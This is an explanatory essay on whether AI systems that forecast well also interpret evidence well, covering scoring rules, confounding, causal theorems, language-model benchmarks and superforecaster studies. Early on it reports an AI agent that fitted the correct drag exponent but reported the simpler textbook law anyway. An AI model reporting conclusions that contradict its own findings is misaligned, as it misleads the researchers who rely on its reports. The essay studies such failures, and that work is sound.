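# Whether an AI system that forecasts well also interprets evidence well

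## What the two skills are and how each is measured

People ask scientific advisers, and now AI systems, to forecast and to interpret evidence. Forecasting means giving a probability, or a range of values, for an outcome the forecaster doesn't yet know. Interpreting evidence means working out which explanation the data support and how strongly, what caused what, and whether the data are enough to settle the question. Researchers test language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) on both skills, usually with separate tests. Because forecasting records are much easier to collect, anyone who wants to rely on such a system for research has a reason to ask whether a good forecasting record also indicates skill at interpreting evidence.

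A small experiment with simulated physics shows how an AI system can forecast well while misinterpreting the evidence. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave an AI agent a table of measurements of a body moving under drag and asked for the law behind them. In the familiar textbook law, drag grows in proportion to speed. In the simulation, it grew with speed raised to the power 1.6. In one run, the agent fitted the power to the data and got about 1.54, but reported the textbook law anyway because it was simpler. When Chauhan used the reported law to predict the motion, its error was about 2% of a fixed reference scale on a later stretch of the same motion and about 8% from new starting conditions. The pass mark was 10%, so the wrong law passed. Because drag damps motion, quite different drag laws can produce similar paths.

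All five drag runs passed the prediction test, but only one recovered the true power. When simulated gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 (Newton's law has 2), the agent found the power in four of five runs. Only one of its five laws predicted the orbit well enough to pass, plausibly because small errors in the coefficients build up over many orbits. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned runs, all with one agent, so the study gives examples of the problem but no estimate of how common it is.

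Chauhan's software ran the same law that the agent reported, so in the drag case the wrong reason produced the right prediction. A language model's stated reason may not be what produced its prediction. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) includes tasks in which a model labelled data points mostly correctly but gave a labelling rule that described a different pattern.

### Forecasting and the Brier score

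The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score means the forecasts were more accurate.

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 0.8 | 1 (it rains) | 0.04 |
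| A strike at the port | 0.6 | 0 (no strike) | 0.36 |
| A bill passes | 0.3 | 0 (it fails) | 0.09 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. As MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?*, someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Published scores may not be directly comparable because conventions vary. MacKay flips the sign so that higher is better, and *Calibration in Context* (2026) sums the squared gaps over every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes/no question (0.33 for these three forecasts).

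Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when q equals p. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can remove it. A forecaster who rightly believes 70% but says 100% to sound decisive raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe.

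Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, one can sort forecasts into bins and count: of the events to which a forecaster gave about 30%, did about 30% occur? Good calibration is not enough for a useful forecast. Where it rains one day in ten, a person who says "10%" every morning has perfect calibration and no idea which days will be wet. That person also scores 0.09, far better than the 0.16 above. *Calibration in Context* makes the reason explicit by splitting the expected score into three parts:

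score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination is the credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency. For the rain forecaster the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.09. Because uncertainty depends on how often the events occur, MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different events. Much of a short record may also be due to luck, and skill becomes clear only over many forecasts. A superforecaster is someone researchers have selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, ideally over enough questions to make luck a poor explanation.

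No term in that sum depends on why the forecaster chose the number.

### Interpreting evidence

One part of interpreting evidence is judging how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. The standard tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. For example, a baker's loaf might come out flat because of either dead yeast or a cool oven. Both explanations predict a flat loaf about equally well, so the flatness doesn't change the odds between them. The baker thinks the oven is three times as likely, so the odds on dead yeast are 1 to 3. Then the baker remembers that the dough had not swelled before it went in. That would happen nine times in ten with dead yeast, but only one time in ten with a cool oven, which had not yet touched the dough. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds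 on dead yeast become 9 to 3, a probability of 75%.

The same arithmetic explains the drag case. Both the textbook law and the true one would pass the prediction test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio near 1 and gives almost no reason to prefer either. The agent's own fit did distinguish between them. Chauhan writes the rule in logarithms, where the log of the final odds is the log of the likelihood ratio plus the log of the starting odds. A familiar law starts with higher odds, so another law becomes more probable only when the evidence for it outweighs that advantage.

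Attributing an effect to a cause raises a different difficulty. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, for AI agents that analyse data, includes a scene about farmland. Farmers irrigate if a subsidy is high enough and the soil beneath lets water through. Irrigation disturbs the topsoil and increases erosion, but permeable soil itself reduces erosion because less water runs off the surface. Permeability is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect and so distorts the link between them.

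The distortion can make a harmful practice look helpful, as an invented example shows. Suppose irrigation increases soil loss by exactly 1 ton per hectare everywhere, from 2 to 3 tons on permeable ground and from 6 to 7 on other ground. If 80% of irrigated fields but only 20% of dry fields lie on permeable ground, the irrigated fields lose 3.8 tons per hectare on average and the dry ones 5.2, so irrigation appears to reduce soil loss by 1.4 tons. An analyst who knew each field's permeability could compare irrigated and dry fields on the same kind of ground and find the true 1-ton increase.

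A forecaster, though, should use the raw averages. If all we know about a field is that it is irrigated, the best estimate of its soil loss is 3.8 tons. The confounder invalidates the causal conclusion, but it doesn't make the forecast less accurate and may even improve it.

Causal analysis has two steps, which call for different abilities. Identification means showing that a causal effect can be worked out from the available data under stated assumptions. Estimation comes after identification and means computing the size of the effect and its uncertainty. A larger sample can make an estimate more precise, but it can't make up for a failure to identify the effect.

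The remaining task is to recognise when the data cannot settle the question. In the farmland scene, Leban and colleagues leave permeability out of the data, so nobody can compare fields with the same permeability. The subsidy changes who irrigates without directly affecting the soil, which makes it what economists call an instrument. Identifying the average effect over all fields from an instrument takes a further assumption, such as that irrigation does the same damage everywhere. Without one, the right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the data do not support an answer. The most common reasoning error among the models that Leban and colleagues tested was claiming an identification that the causal structure does not support, usually by relying on an instrument.

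### Three levels of question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, sorts questions into three levels. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, by Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, labels them seeing, doing and imagining. Here is an example of each, using the invented farmland numbers.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is seen | How much soil do irrigated fields lose? | 3.8 tons |
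| What would follow an action | How much would fields lose on average if every farmer irrigated? | 5 tons |
| What would have happened otherwise | This irrigated field lost 7 tons. How much would it have lost dry? | 6 tons |

The figures 3.8 and 5 differ because a rule making everyone irrigate would include the erosion-prone fields that farmers now leave dry. The last answer depends on the assumption that irrigation adds 1 ton in every field. An average effect of 1 ton would not be enough, since some fields might suffer more and others not at all. Mathematicians have proved that answers at one level do not, in general, determine the answers at the next.

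Most forecasting questions are at the level of observation. An interventional forecast, one level up, predicts what would happen if someone changed a factor. The wording of a question can hide the difference. "How much soil will this field lose, given that its owner irrigates?" calls for a forecast from an observation, and the owner's choice to irrigate is itself a clue about the soil. "How much will it lose if we make the owner irrigate?" calls for an interventional forecast, where irrigation is no longer a clue because the owner didn't choose it.

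### Where the right answers come from

A forecast is scored against what happened, so anyone can compute the score without judging the forecaster's reasoning. The main threat is leakage, which occurs when a model has access, through training data or search, to information from after the date at which it is supposed to forecast. Live tests such as ForecastBench avoid leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet, but the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) instead replays past questions and hides all articles published after a simulated date. That cannot remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working without search, answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those that opened after the model's training data ended.

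Evaluators who want to score interpretation can't get the right answer by waiting for a future event, because no such event will show why something happened. They need another source for it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) notes that forecasting has no single correct path of reasoning to check a model's explanation against, so an explanation that mentions only permitted facts may still hide the model's use of leaked knowledge.

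Researchers can build the correct answer into simulated data. Leban and colleagues generate their data from a hidden causal model, so they know the true effect and whether the data can reveal it. They can therefore count abstention as correct when the data can't reveal the effect and as a failure when it can. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent experiments on one simulated crystal, predicts the resonance frequency of another, and submits its account of which properties influence which. *CausaLab* scores the prediction and the account separately. Simulations like these provide exact answers, but they are small. CausaLab's have three to seven variables and mostly linear relations, and success there may not carry over to a hospital's records or a real training run.

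An experiment can supply the answer in the real world. If a coin toss decides which fields get water, permeability no longer influences which ones are irrigated, and the raw difference between the two groups estimates the effect. Researchers can then use that estimate to check an earlier conclusion from observational data. But experiments are slow and often impossible, and they can't settle questions about a single case, because no field can be both irrigated and unirrigated in the same season.

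Otherwise evaluators rely on human judgement. After each question resolved, Chi and colleagues had AI agents reconstruct the chain of events that led to the outcome, then scored forecasters' reasoning by how many of the key events it had named. Paid reviewers checked 492 of these events and accepted 68%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the claim, and left the rest undecided. They did not check every causal link between events. This kind of reasoning score measures agreement with a plausible reconstruction, which is much weaker than agreement with the truth.

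### How to tell whether the skills separate

Finding that the two skills are separate would mean that, after adjusting for general ability, skill at one task does little to predict skill at the other. The adjustment matters because newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Three tests are relevant to whether the skills are separate.

Evaluators score many models on both skills and check whether the scores are still correlated after controlling for general ability. Suppose the two skills correlate at 0.64, and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability. The partial correlation is then zero, because its numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8, so general ability would account for the whole correlation between the two skills. Noise can also hide a real link. An unreliable test of interpretation correlates weakly with everything, so the two skills may look separate when they are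 not.

*Systems strong at one and weak at the other.* Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2-high, an OpenAI model since superseded, predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of six-variable problems when it had only passive records. Its account of the causal links scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it could also run its own experiments, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its causal score rose to 0.80. These opposite changes are stronger evidence that the two skills are distinct than the gap between 92% and 0.47, because those scores are on different scales and the gap might only mean that the causal task is harder. Two systems with opposite strengths on the same problems would be better evidence still, since a difference in difficulty could not explain both results.

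*Training one skill and measuring the other.* Developers can train a model on resolved forecasting questions, reward it by its Brier score, and test its causal conclusions before and after. Training a second copy for as long on unrelated material shows how much of any gain comes from extra training alone. This is the only one of the three tests that can show a causal connection between the skills, because it deliberately changes one of them, while correlations and profiles describe models as they are. If the model's causal conclusions don't improve, the skills may be distinct, or the training may have taught something narrow, such as avoiding extreme probabilities, that improves the Brier score without making the model better at working out what will happen.

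## What mathematics says about predicting without knowing causes

On the invented farmland, the raw averages gave good forecasts but bad advice about irrigation. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved several results about how general that problem is. Some show that even perfect predictions don't determine the causes, while others show that an agent that copes well with enough different changes must have learned them. These results are compatible because they start from different assumptions, so what they imply for a language model depends on which assumptions it meets.

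### A safety review that looks harmful

Suppose a regulator has records on 500 high-risk and 500 low-risk AI deployments. It has reviewed the safety of most of the high-risk deployments but few of the low-risk ones.

| | With a review | Incidents | Without a review | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Low-risk | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| All | 500 | 82 (16.4%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

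Within each risk class, systems with a review had fewer incidents. The comparison reverses in the bottom row because risk class is a confounder. Four in five of the systems with a review are high-risk, compared with one in five of the others.

A forecaster who knows only whether a system has had a review should say 16.4% if it has and 10% if it hasn't. The regulator wants to know something else, namely what would happen if staff reviewed everything, or nothing. Either policy would apply to the whole mix of systems, half of them high-risk, so the averages have to use that mix:

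review everything: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

review nothing: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

The present incident rate is 13.2%. Reviewing every system would therefore prevent 22 incidents per thousand systems, and abolishing reviews would add 43. A regulator who mistook the forecaster's numbers for the effect of a review would abolish reviews, expecting the rate to fall to 10%, but it would rise to 17.5%.

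A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake. One who understands that reviews help might predict 11% for systems with a review and 17.5% for those without. Under the present policy, these forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.118, compared with 0.115 for ignoring reviews and predicting 13.2% every time, and 0.114 for using the raw rates of 16.4% and 10%. The correct causal figures make the worst forecasts of the three because they describe outcomes under a policy that nobody has adopted.

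The conflict disappears if the forecaster also knows each system's risk class. The best forecasts are then the four percentages inside the table. Within each class, the difference between the percentages with and without a review also gives the effect of the review, provided the two groups of systems were otherwise alike.

### Two hospitals with the same records

The regulator can't confirm that condition from its records. Reviews might instead do nothing, while careful companies both volunteer for them and have fewer incidents. Every count in the table could then be the same, but the incident rate would stay at 13.2% whatever the regulator did.

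Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that such ambiguity is the normal case. Their simplest example can be pictured as two hospitals, North and South, that use the same drug. Patients have two hidden traits, each present in half of them and independent of the other. At North, only patients with the first trait get the drug and only those with the second recover, so the drug makes no difference. At South, doctors give the drug to patients who have both traits or neither. Patients with the first trait recover with or without the drug, while those without it recover only if they have the second trait and take the drug.

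| First trait | Second trait | Gets the drug at South | Recovers | Would recover if given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At each of two hypothetical hospitals, North and South, a quarter of the patients take a drug and recover, a quarter take it and don't, a quarter recover without it, and a quarter do neither. If doctors gave everyone the drug, half would recover at North and three quarters at South. The patients at South who would recover only with the drug are exactly the ones its doctors never treat, so the records don't show the benefit. A forecaster who says 50% for every patient has the best possible expected score at either hospital but can't tell which one has the useful drug, though a randomized trial would show this.

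The general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, concerns structural causal models. Such a model consists of some variables, a rule that sets each one from the others and from hidden factors, and the probabilities of the hidden factors. For every such model there is another that produces the same observations but gives a different answer about some action. If the variables are related, one can build a model in which a single hidden factor drives all of them and none affects another, much as in the story of the careful companies. If the variables are unrelated, one can add an effect that doesn't show in the observations, as at South. The theorem also shows that, at the next step up Pearl's hierarchy, even complete experimental results can't settle some questions about what would have happened, except in a vanishingly small set of models.

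More computing power can't close these gaps. But Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't rule out causal inference in general, since an analyst can often work out an effect from observations by adding assumptions about which factors influence which. In the regulator's case, it was enough to assume that risk class was the only confounder. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also treat it as basic to the subject that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical association.

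### When the wrong model predicts better

At the two hospitals, good prediction was compatible with both the right and the wrong causal story. Sometimes a forecaster does better with a model that is known to be wrong. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains why by splitting a model's expected squared error on a new case into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

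Noise is the scatter that would remain even if we knew the underlying relationship perfectly. Bias is the gap between the true relationship and the model's average prediction across all the samples it might have been fitted to. Variance measures how much the predictions would change from one sample to another. A scientist who wants to explain something tries to eliminate bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error from all three and may accept some bias in return for a larger cut in variance.

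Shmueli illustrates this with regression, the standard method for fitting an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. Suppose the true relationship has two predictors and an analyst leaves out the second. The shorter model has lower average error when

σ² > β² × S,

where σ² is the noise, β is the true weight of the missing predictor, and S is the sum, over the data, of the squared part of that predictor which the other can't account for. The wrong model therefore tends to win when the data are noisy or few, when the missing factor has a small effect or varies little, and when the two predictors move together.

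For example, suppose each unit of fertilizer adds 1 to a crop's yield and each unit of irrigation adds 0.5. Both vary by about one unit around their averages, and the noise is 9. Farmers who use more fertilizer also tend to use more irrigation, with a correlation of 0.8. S is then about 0.36 times the number of fields, so the condition becomes 9 > 0.09 × the number of fields. With fewer than 100 fields, the analyst predicts better by ignoring irrigation.

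| Fields | Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | True, both predictors | 9 | 0 | 0.36 | 9.36 |
| 50 | Fertilizer only | 9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 9.27 |
| 200 | True, both predictors | 9 | 0 | 0.09 | 9.09 |
| 200 | Fertilizer only | 9 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 9.135 |

Because the shorter model leaves out irrigation, its weight for fertilizer includes part of irrigation's effect and averages 1.4 instead of 1. This is harmless as long as farmers keep using the two together, but a farmer who relied on the model and added only fertilizer would benefit less than it predicted.

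This problem shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the two hospitals look identical however many patients they treat. The variance term can still matter for a language model with a vast training set, because more text doesn't increase the number of wars or financial crises in history. For rare events, a crude rule may remain more accurate for a long time.

Predictive success still has scientific value. Shmueli recommends using it to check theories against reality and to compare them. But she treats explanatory power and predictive power as separate dimensions of a model. Her example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which sailors used for navigation long after scientists had shown that the planets don't circle the Earth.

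### What adaptable agents must have learned

In all these examples, the world carries on as before. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it also makes good decisions after the world changes. They measure the agent's decisions by regret, the gap between the expected payoff of those decisions and the best possible expected payoff.

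A hypothetical insurer illustrates the idea behind the proof. It covers systems with the same mix of risks as the regulator's and charges 15% of the payout, so it should sell whenever the chance of an incident is below 15%. The example assumes that the insurer always decides correctly and that an observer sees only whether it sells. When the insurer is told that the regulator now reviews everything, it sells, so the risk must be below 15%. To find out how far below, the observer adds a saboteur who causes an incident with a known probability, and raises that probability until the insurer stops selling. This happens at about 4.5%. The total risk is then 15%, so the risk without the saboteur must be about 11%.

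The same method works when the regulator reviews nothing. The insurer refuses to sell until the observer adds a safeguard with a one-in-seven chance of preventing any incident, so the original risk was 17.5%. The observer has worked out the effect of reviews from a series of yes-or-no decisions.

Richens and Everitt generalize this procedure. Their algorithm finds the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches, and works back from those points to the causal model. For almost all decision problems that meet their conditions, if an agent has zero regret under every such mixture, one can recover the full causal model of everything that affects its payoff from its policy. If the agent has a little regret, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that someone with the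 causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do well after changes to every variable in its environment, including ones it can't see. Each change must follow a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing a value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent must also know what has changed. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because an agent that copes without being told would cope equally well if told. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the environment. Most forecasts meet this last condition, so the theorem applies to forecasters who remain accurate under all the changes, but not to others.

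A good record on ordinary forecasting questions is much weaker evidence of causal knowledge. Such questions may cover policy changes and other shocks, but governments usually act in response to events, so their policy changes are usually not random. A government may impose a tariff because of a recession, much as a farmer irrigates because the soil is dry. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

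A second theorem covers agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent whose actions move its environment from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of those probabilities. They assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that sees the current state completely. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, and on every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. One can then recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

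√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and note which alternative it pursues, since a competent agent picks the one more likely to succeed. If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, the error in the estimated probability of a transition is at most about 7.5 percentage points when the true probability is 50%. When the true probability is 1%, the bound is 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself. A very capable agent can therefore have learned nothing about rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

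The result does not hold for an agent that optimizes only the immediate outcome of its next action. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its choices carry no information about them. They also tested their method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

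This world model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the result of each available action, but it needn't show how variables within a state affect one another. Suppose a machine runs hot and noisy when an agent presses a button. The agent can learn how often the button produces heat and noise without learning whether the heat causes the noise or one part produces both. It then knows enough to pursue new goals with the same button. But if an engineer fits a cooling fan, the agent needs to know whether the heat causes the noise to predict whether cooling the machine will make it quieter. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

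*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model that simulates the environments in which general-purpose agents work, cites the theorem to argue that such agents need world models. The 2025 proof doesn't fully cover these agents, because it assumes that an agent sees the whole state of its environment, and an agent browsing the web sees only a small part. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

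### Text that already contains causal claims

The hierarchy theorem is about observations such as who took a drug and who recovered. Language models learn from text, which also includes textbooks, reports of randomized trials and statements that one thing causes another. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) call this a loophole in the theorem. For example, a person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by analysing measurements taken up a mountain or by reading it in an encyclopedia.

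A "meta causal model" is a causal model whose ordinary observations include answers about the effects of actions in another system. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, but data on chocolate and prizes alone can't show whether chocolate helps. If a text explains that wealth drives both, a model that has learned to reproduce that explanation can correctly answer that handing out chocolate wouldn't produce more laureates.

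Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the fact was in the training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. They call such models "causal parrots". To prove the conjecture, they would have to trace the causal facts in the training text and show that reciting them minimizes the error, which they concede is close to infeasible. Their experiments test only whether models give correct causal answers, which could come from either recitation or reasoning.

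Some of their own results don't fit the conjecture well. They gave models a chain of causes and asked whether one thing causes another, sometimes using invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", about which no training text could have contained facts. OpenAI's GPT-3 got none of the six invented-word questions right, but GPT-4, a 2023 model, got all six without worked examples. GPT-4 might have learned a general rule about chains of causes from its training text, but applying a rule to new terms is more than recitation. The problems were very simple, though, and none required the model to infer a cause from data.

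In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Li and colleagues defend a view similar to the parrots argument. They wrote causal questions from news published after the models' training data ended, and all four models they tested did markedly worse than on older question sets. The models, among them GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. The drop is consistent with the models relying on memory, but the new questions may also have been harder. Chi, Li and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that models trained to predict the next word learn the order of words, which is often not the order of causes. This makes causes harder to learn, but it doesn't prove that a model can't learn them, since predicting the next word of a good explanation may require working out what caused what.

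The most direct challenge to the parrots argument is that text can teach methods as well as facts. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask whether someone could learn to run new experiments by reading about past ones. They trained an agent purely by imitation, on records of an expert who changed each of five variables in turn, observed the effects, and used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The variable D never influenced E, directly or indirectly, in the training records, but it was the main influence on E in the test. The agent discovered this link by experiment and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlations.

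The method failed when the agent could only watch during the test instead of running its own experiments, as one would expect from the hierarchy theorem. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model trained only to predict text could apply a strategy for experimenting to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations in its prompt.

How much the theorem limits a language model depends on what the model has learned from text. Suppose someone gives a model the regulator's bottom row and asks whether reviews cause incidents. The model might recall a trial in which a regulator assigned reviews at random. If there was no such trial, it might know that regulators usually review the most dangerous systems first, ask for the figures by risk class, and arrive at 11% and 17.5%. It would then have taken from text the kind of assumption that the theorem shows is necessary. But the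 model may not be able to tell from general knowledge whether careful companies volunteered for reviews. If it can't, it should either propose an experiment or decline to estimate the effect. Text also contains false causal claims, and a claim's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is true.

The theorems about agents are consistent with this. They specify what an adaptable agent must have learned, but not where it learned it. Richens and Everitt add that if the training data don't contain enough information to identify a causal model, training can't produce one, or the adaptability that depends on it. Reports of experiments can provide some of that information when passive records of the same events would not.

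### Which forecasts need causal knowledge

Forecasting events that nobody intervenes in does not always require causal knowledge. As long as the regulator's staff keep choosing systems in the same way, 16.4% and 10% remain the right forecasts for anyone who knows only the review status, whatever that person believes about reviews. Causal knowledge may still help, for instance by helping the forecaster see that a change of policy will make those figures obsolete.

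Forecasting the result of a single action also requires very little knowledge of causes. If a trial has shown that incidents fall to 11% when staff review everything, a forecaster can repeat that number without knowing how reviews work.

Predicting without knowing causes stops being practical when there are many possible actions. A regulator with ten rules it can impose or drop has 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody will have tried most of them. A forecaster who is reliably right about untried combinations must know something about how the rules interact. If the forecasts guide good decisions under every change that Richens and Everitt consider, that knowledge amounts to a causal model. Accuracy across many different actions is therefore much better evidence of causal knowledge than accuracy about events in which nobody intervened.

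Even so, an AI with a causal model of one system may not be able to work out the causes in another. A language model might predict the effects of many drugs because it has learned from decades of published trials, and still misread the results table from a new trial. The theorems also don't guarantee that a system can report what it has learned. Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can extract a world model from the agent's choices, but they explicitly make no claim about what the agent itself knows.

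## Whether the two skills separate in people

The theorems allow for a person who forecasts well and misunderstands causes, or the reverse. In systematic studies, however, accurate forecasters also tend to be better at weighing evidence, at least when a problem supplies the probabilities they need. Researchers have hardly tested whether they are better at working out causes from messy data. Many people believe that both mismatched types are common. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a recorded seminar, Tetlock (2015) gave the example of the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, who in Tetlock's view asks unusually good questions about world affairs but has shown no sign of forecasting them well. Tetlock's impression deserves some weight because he is a psychologist who helped to run the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters.

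### Superforecasters on laboratory problems

Psychologists distinguish correspondence, which is how well judgements match the facts, from coherence, which is how well they follow the rules of logic and probability. Forecasting scores measure correspondence. Most earlier studies had found only weak links between the two, but those studies had seldom included people of very different ability. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) therefore tested superforecasters in *How generalizable is good judgment?* Evaluators now use superforecasters as a human benchmark for AI systems.

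These superforecasters came from four tournaments sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of people took part, and each year the organizers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues compared them with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates who had never forecast. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates. The second, six months later, had 67, 90 and 186 respectively, including some of the same forecasters.

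One task in the first survey was a spy story in which participants had intercepted a message from either the Red team or the Blue team. The message was written in a cipher called Alpha and sent at low frequency. To work out who sent it, participants could steal two of four records: one for each team's use of Alpha and one for each team's use of low frequency. The right choice is to take both teams' records for the same feature. Someone who learns only that Red uses Alpha 80% of the time can't tell whether the cipher is evidence for Red, because Blue may use it just as often, which would make the likelihood ratio 1.

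Two of the six possible pairs of records are right, so a person choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. Superforecasters chose a right pair 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Only the superforecasters beat chance, and they barely did so. Most of them picked records that can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

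They did better at choosing between two medical tests. A patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another. The first test is positive in 90% of patients with the more likely disease and 20% of patients with the other. The second is positive in 90% of patients with the less likely disease and 10% of patients with the other. The second test is better, because a doctor who follows its result treats the right disease 90% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9), compared with 88% for the first (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8). Many people still prefer the first because it will probably confirm what they already suspect. In another question, the right answer was to refuse a scan because its result could never change which treatment was best.

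The second survey contained five problems that require Bayes' rule, the likelihood-ratio arithmetic from the baker's loaf example. In the best known, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 80 in 1,030, or 7.8%. People often answer something close to 80% because they ignore how rare the disease is.

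| Correct answers | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the right records | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choosing the better test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Refusing the useless scan | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

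On four of the five Bayesian problems, the superforecasters were right about twice as often as the regular forecasters, or more, but on three of the five, most superforecasters were still wrong. In nine of ten comparisons, their wrong answers were about as far off as those of the other groups. More superforecasters seem to know Bayes' rule and think to apply it, but there is little sign that the rest judge evidence better than anyone else.

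Mellers and colleagues also asked participants to turn phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" into numbers. Superforecasters usually gave narrower ranges for each phrase and put more distance between the most extreme phrases. The researchers then checked whether people who did well on one measure also did well on the others. The correlations were all positive but small, from 0.08 to 0.39, with an average of 0.20. In each survey, the largest was between the two measures from the phrase task. Coherence, which covers the problems in the table, is the only measure that resembles interpreting evidence. Its correlation with the other two averaged about 0.15.

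None of those correlations involves forecasting accuracy. To include it, Mellers and colleagues combined all the measures into one score per person and correlated that score with being a superforecaster. The correlation was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. They estimated that a perfectly reliable score would have given 0.73 and 0.84 (their discussion section has 0.82 for the second), and concluded that good judgement may be more of a single skill than psychologists had thought. The correction is large because the combined scores were noisy. The published figures imply reliabilities of about 0.4 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Anyone using such a test would have only the noisy score, so the uncorrected correlations better indicate its practical value.

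Even those figures probably overstate the link. They compare superforecasters with everyone else, including students who had no degree and were under 20 on average. All the superforecasters had degrees, and about two thirds had postgraduate degrees. The regular forecasters are a fairer comparison, but they had worked alone and without training in probability, while superforecasters had worked in elite teams. Superforecasters also score higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster. Education, teamwork and intelligence could each improve both forecasting and performance on these problems. Mellers and colleagues did not adjust for these confounders, so their results show that the skills go together, but not whether they would in people of equal general ability.

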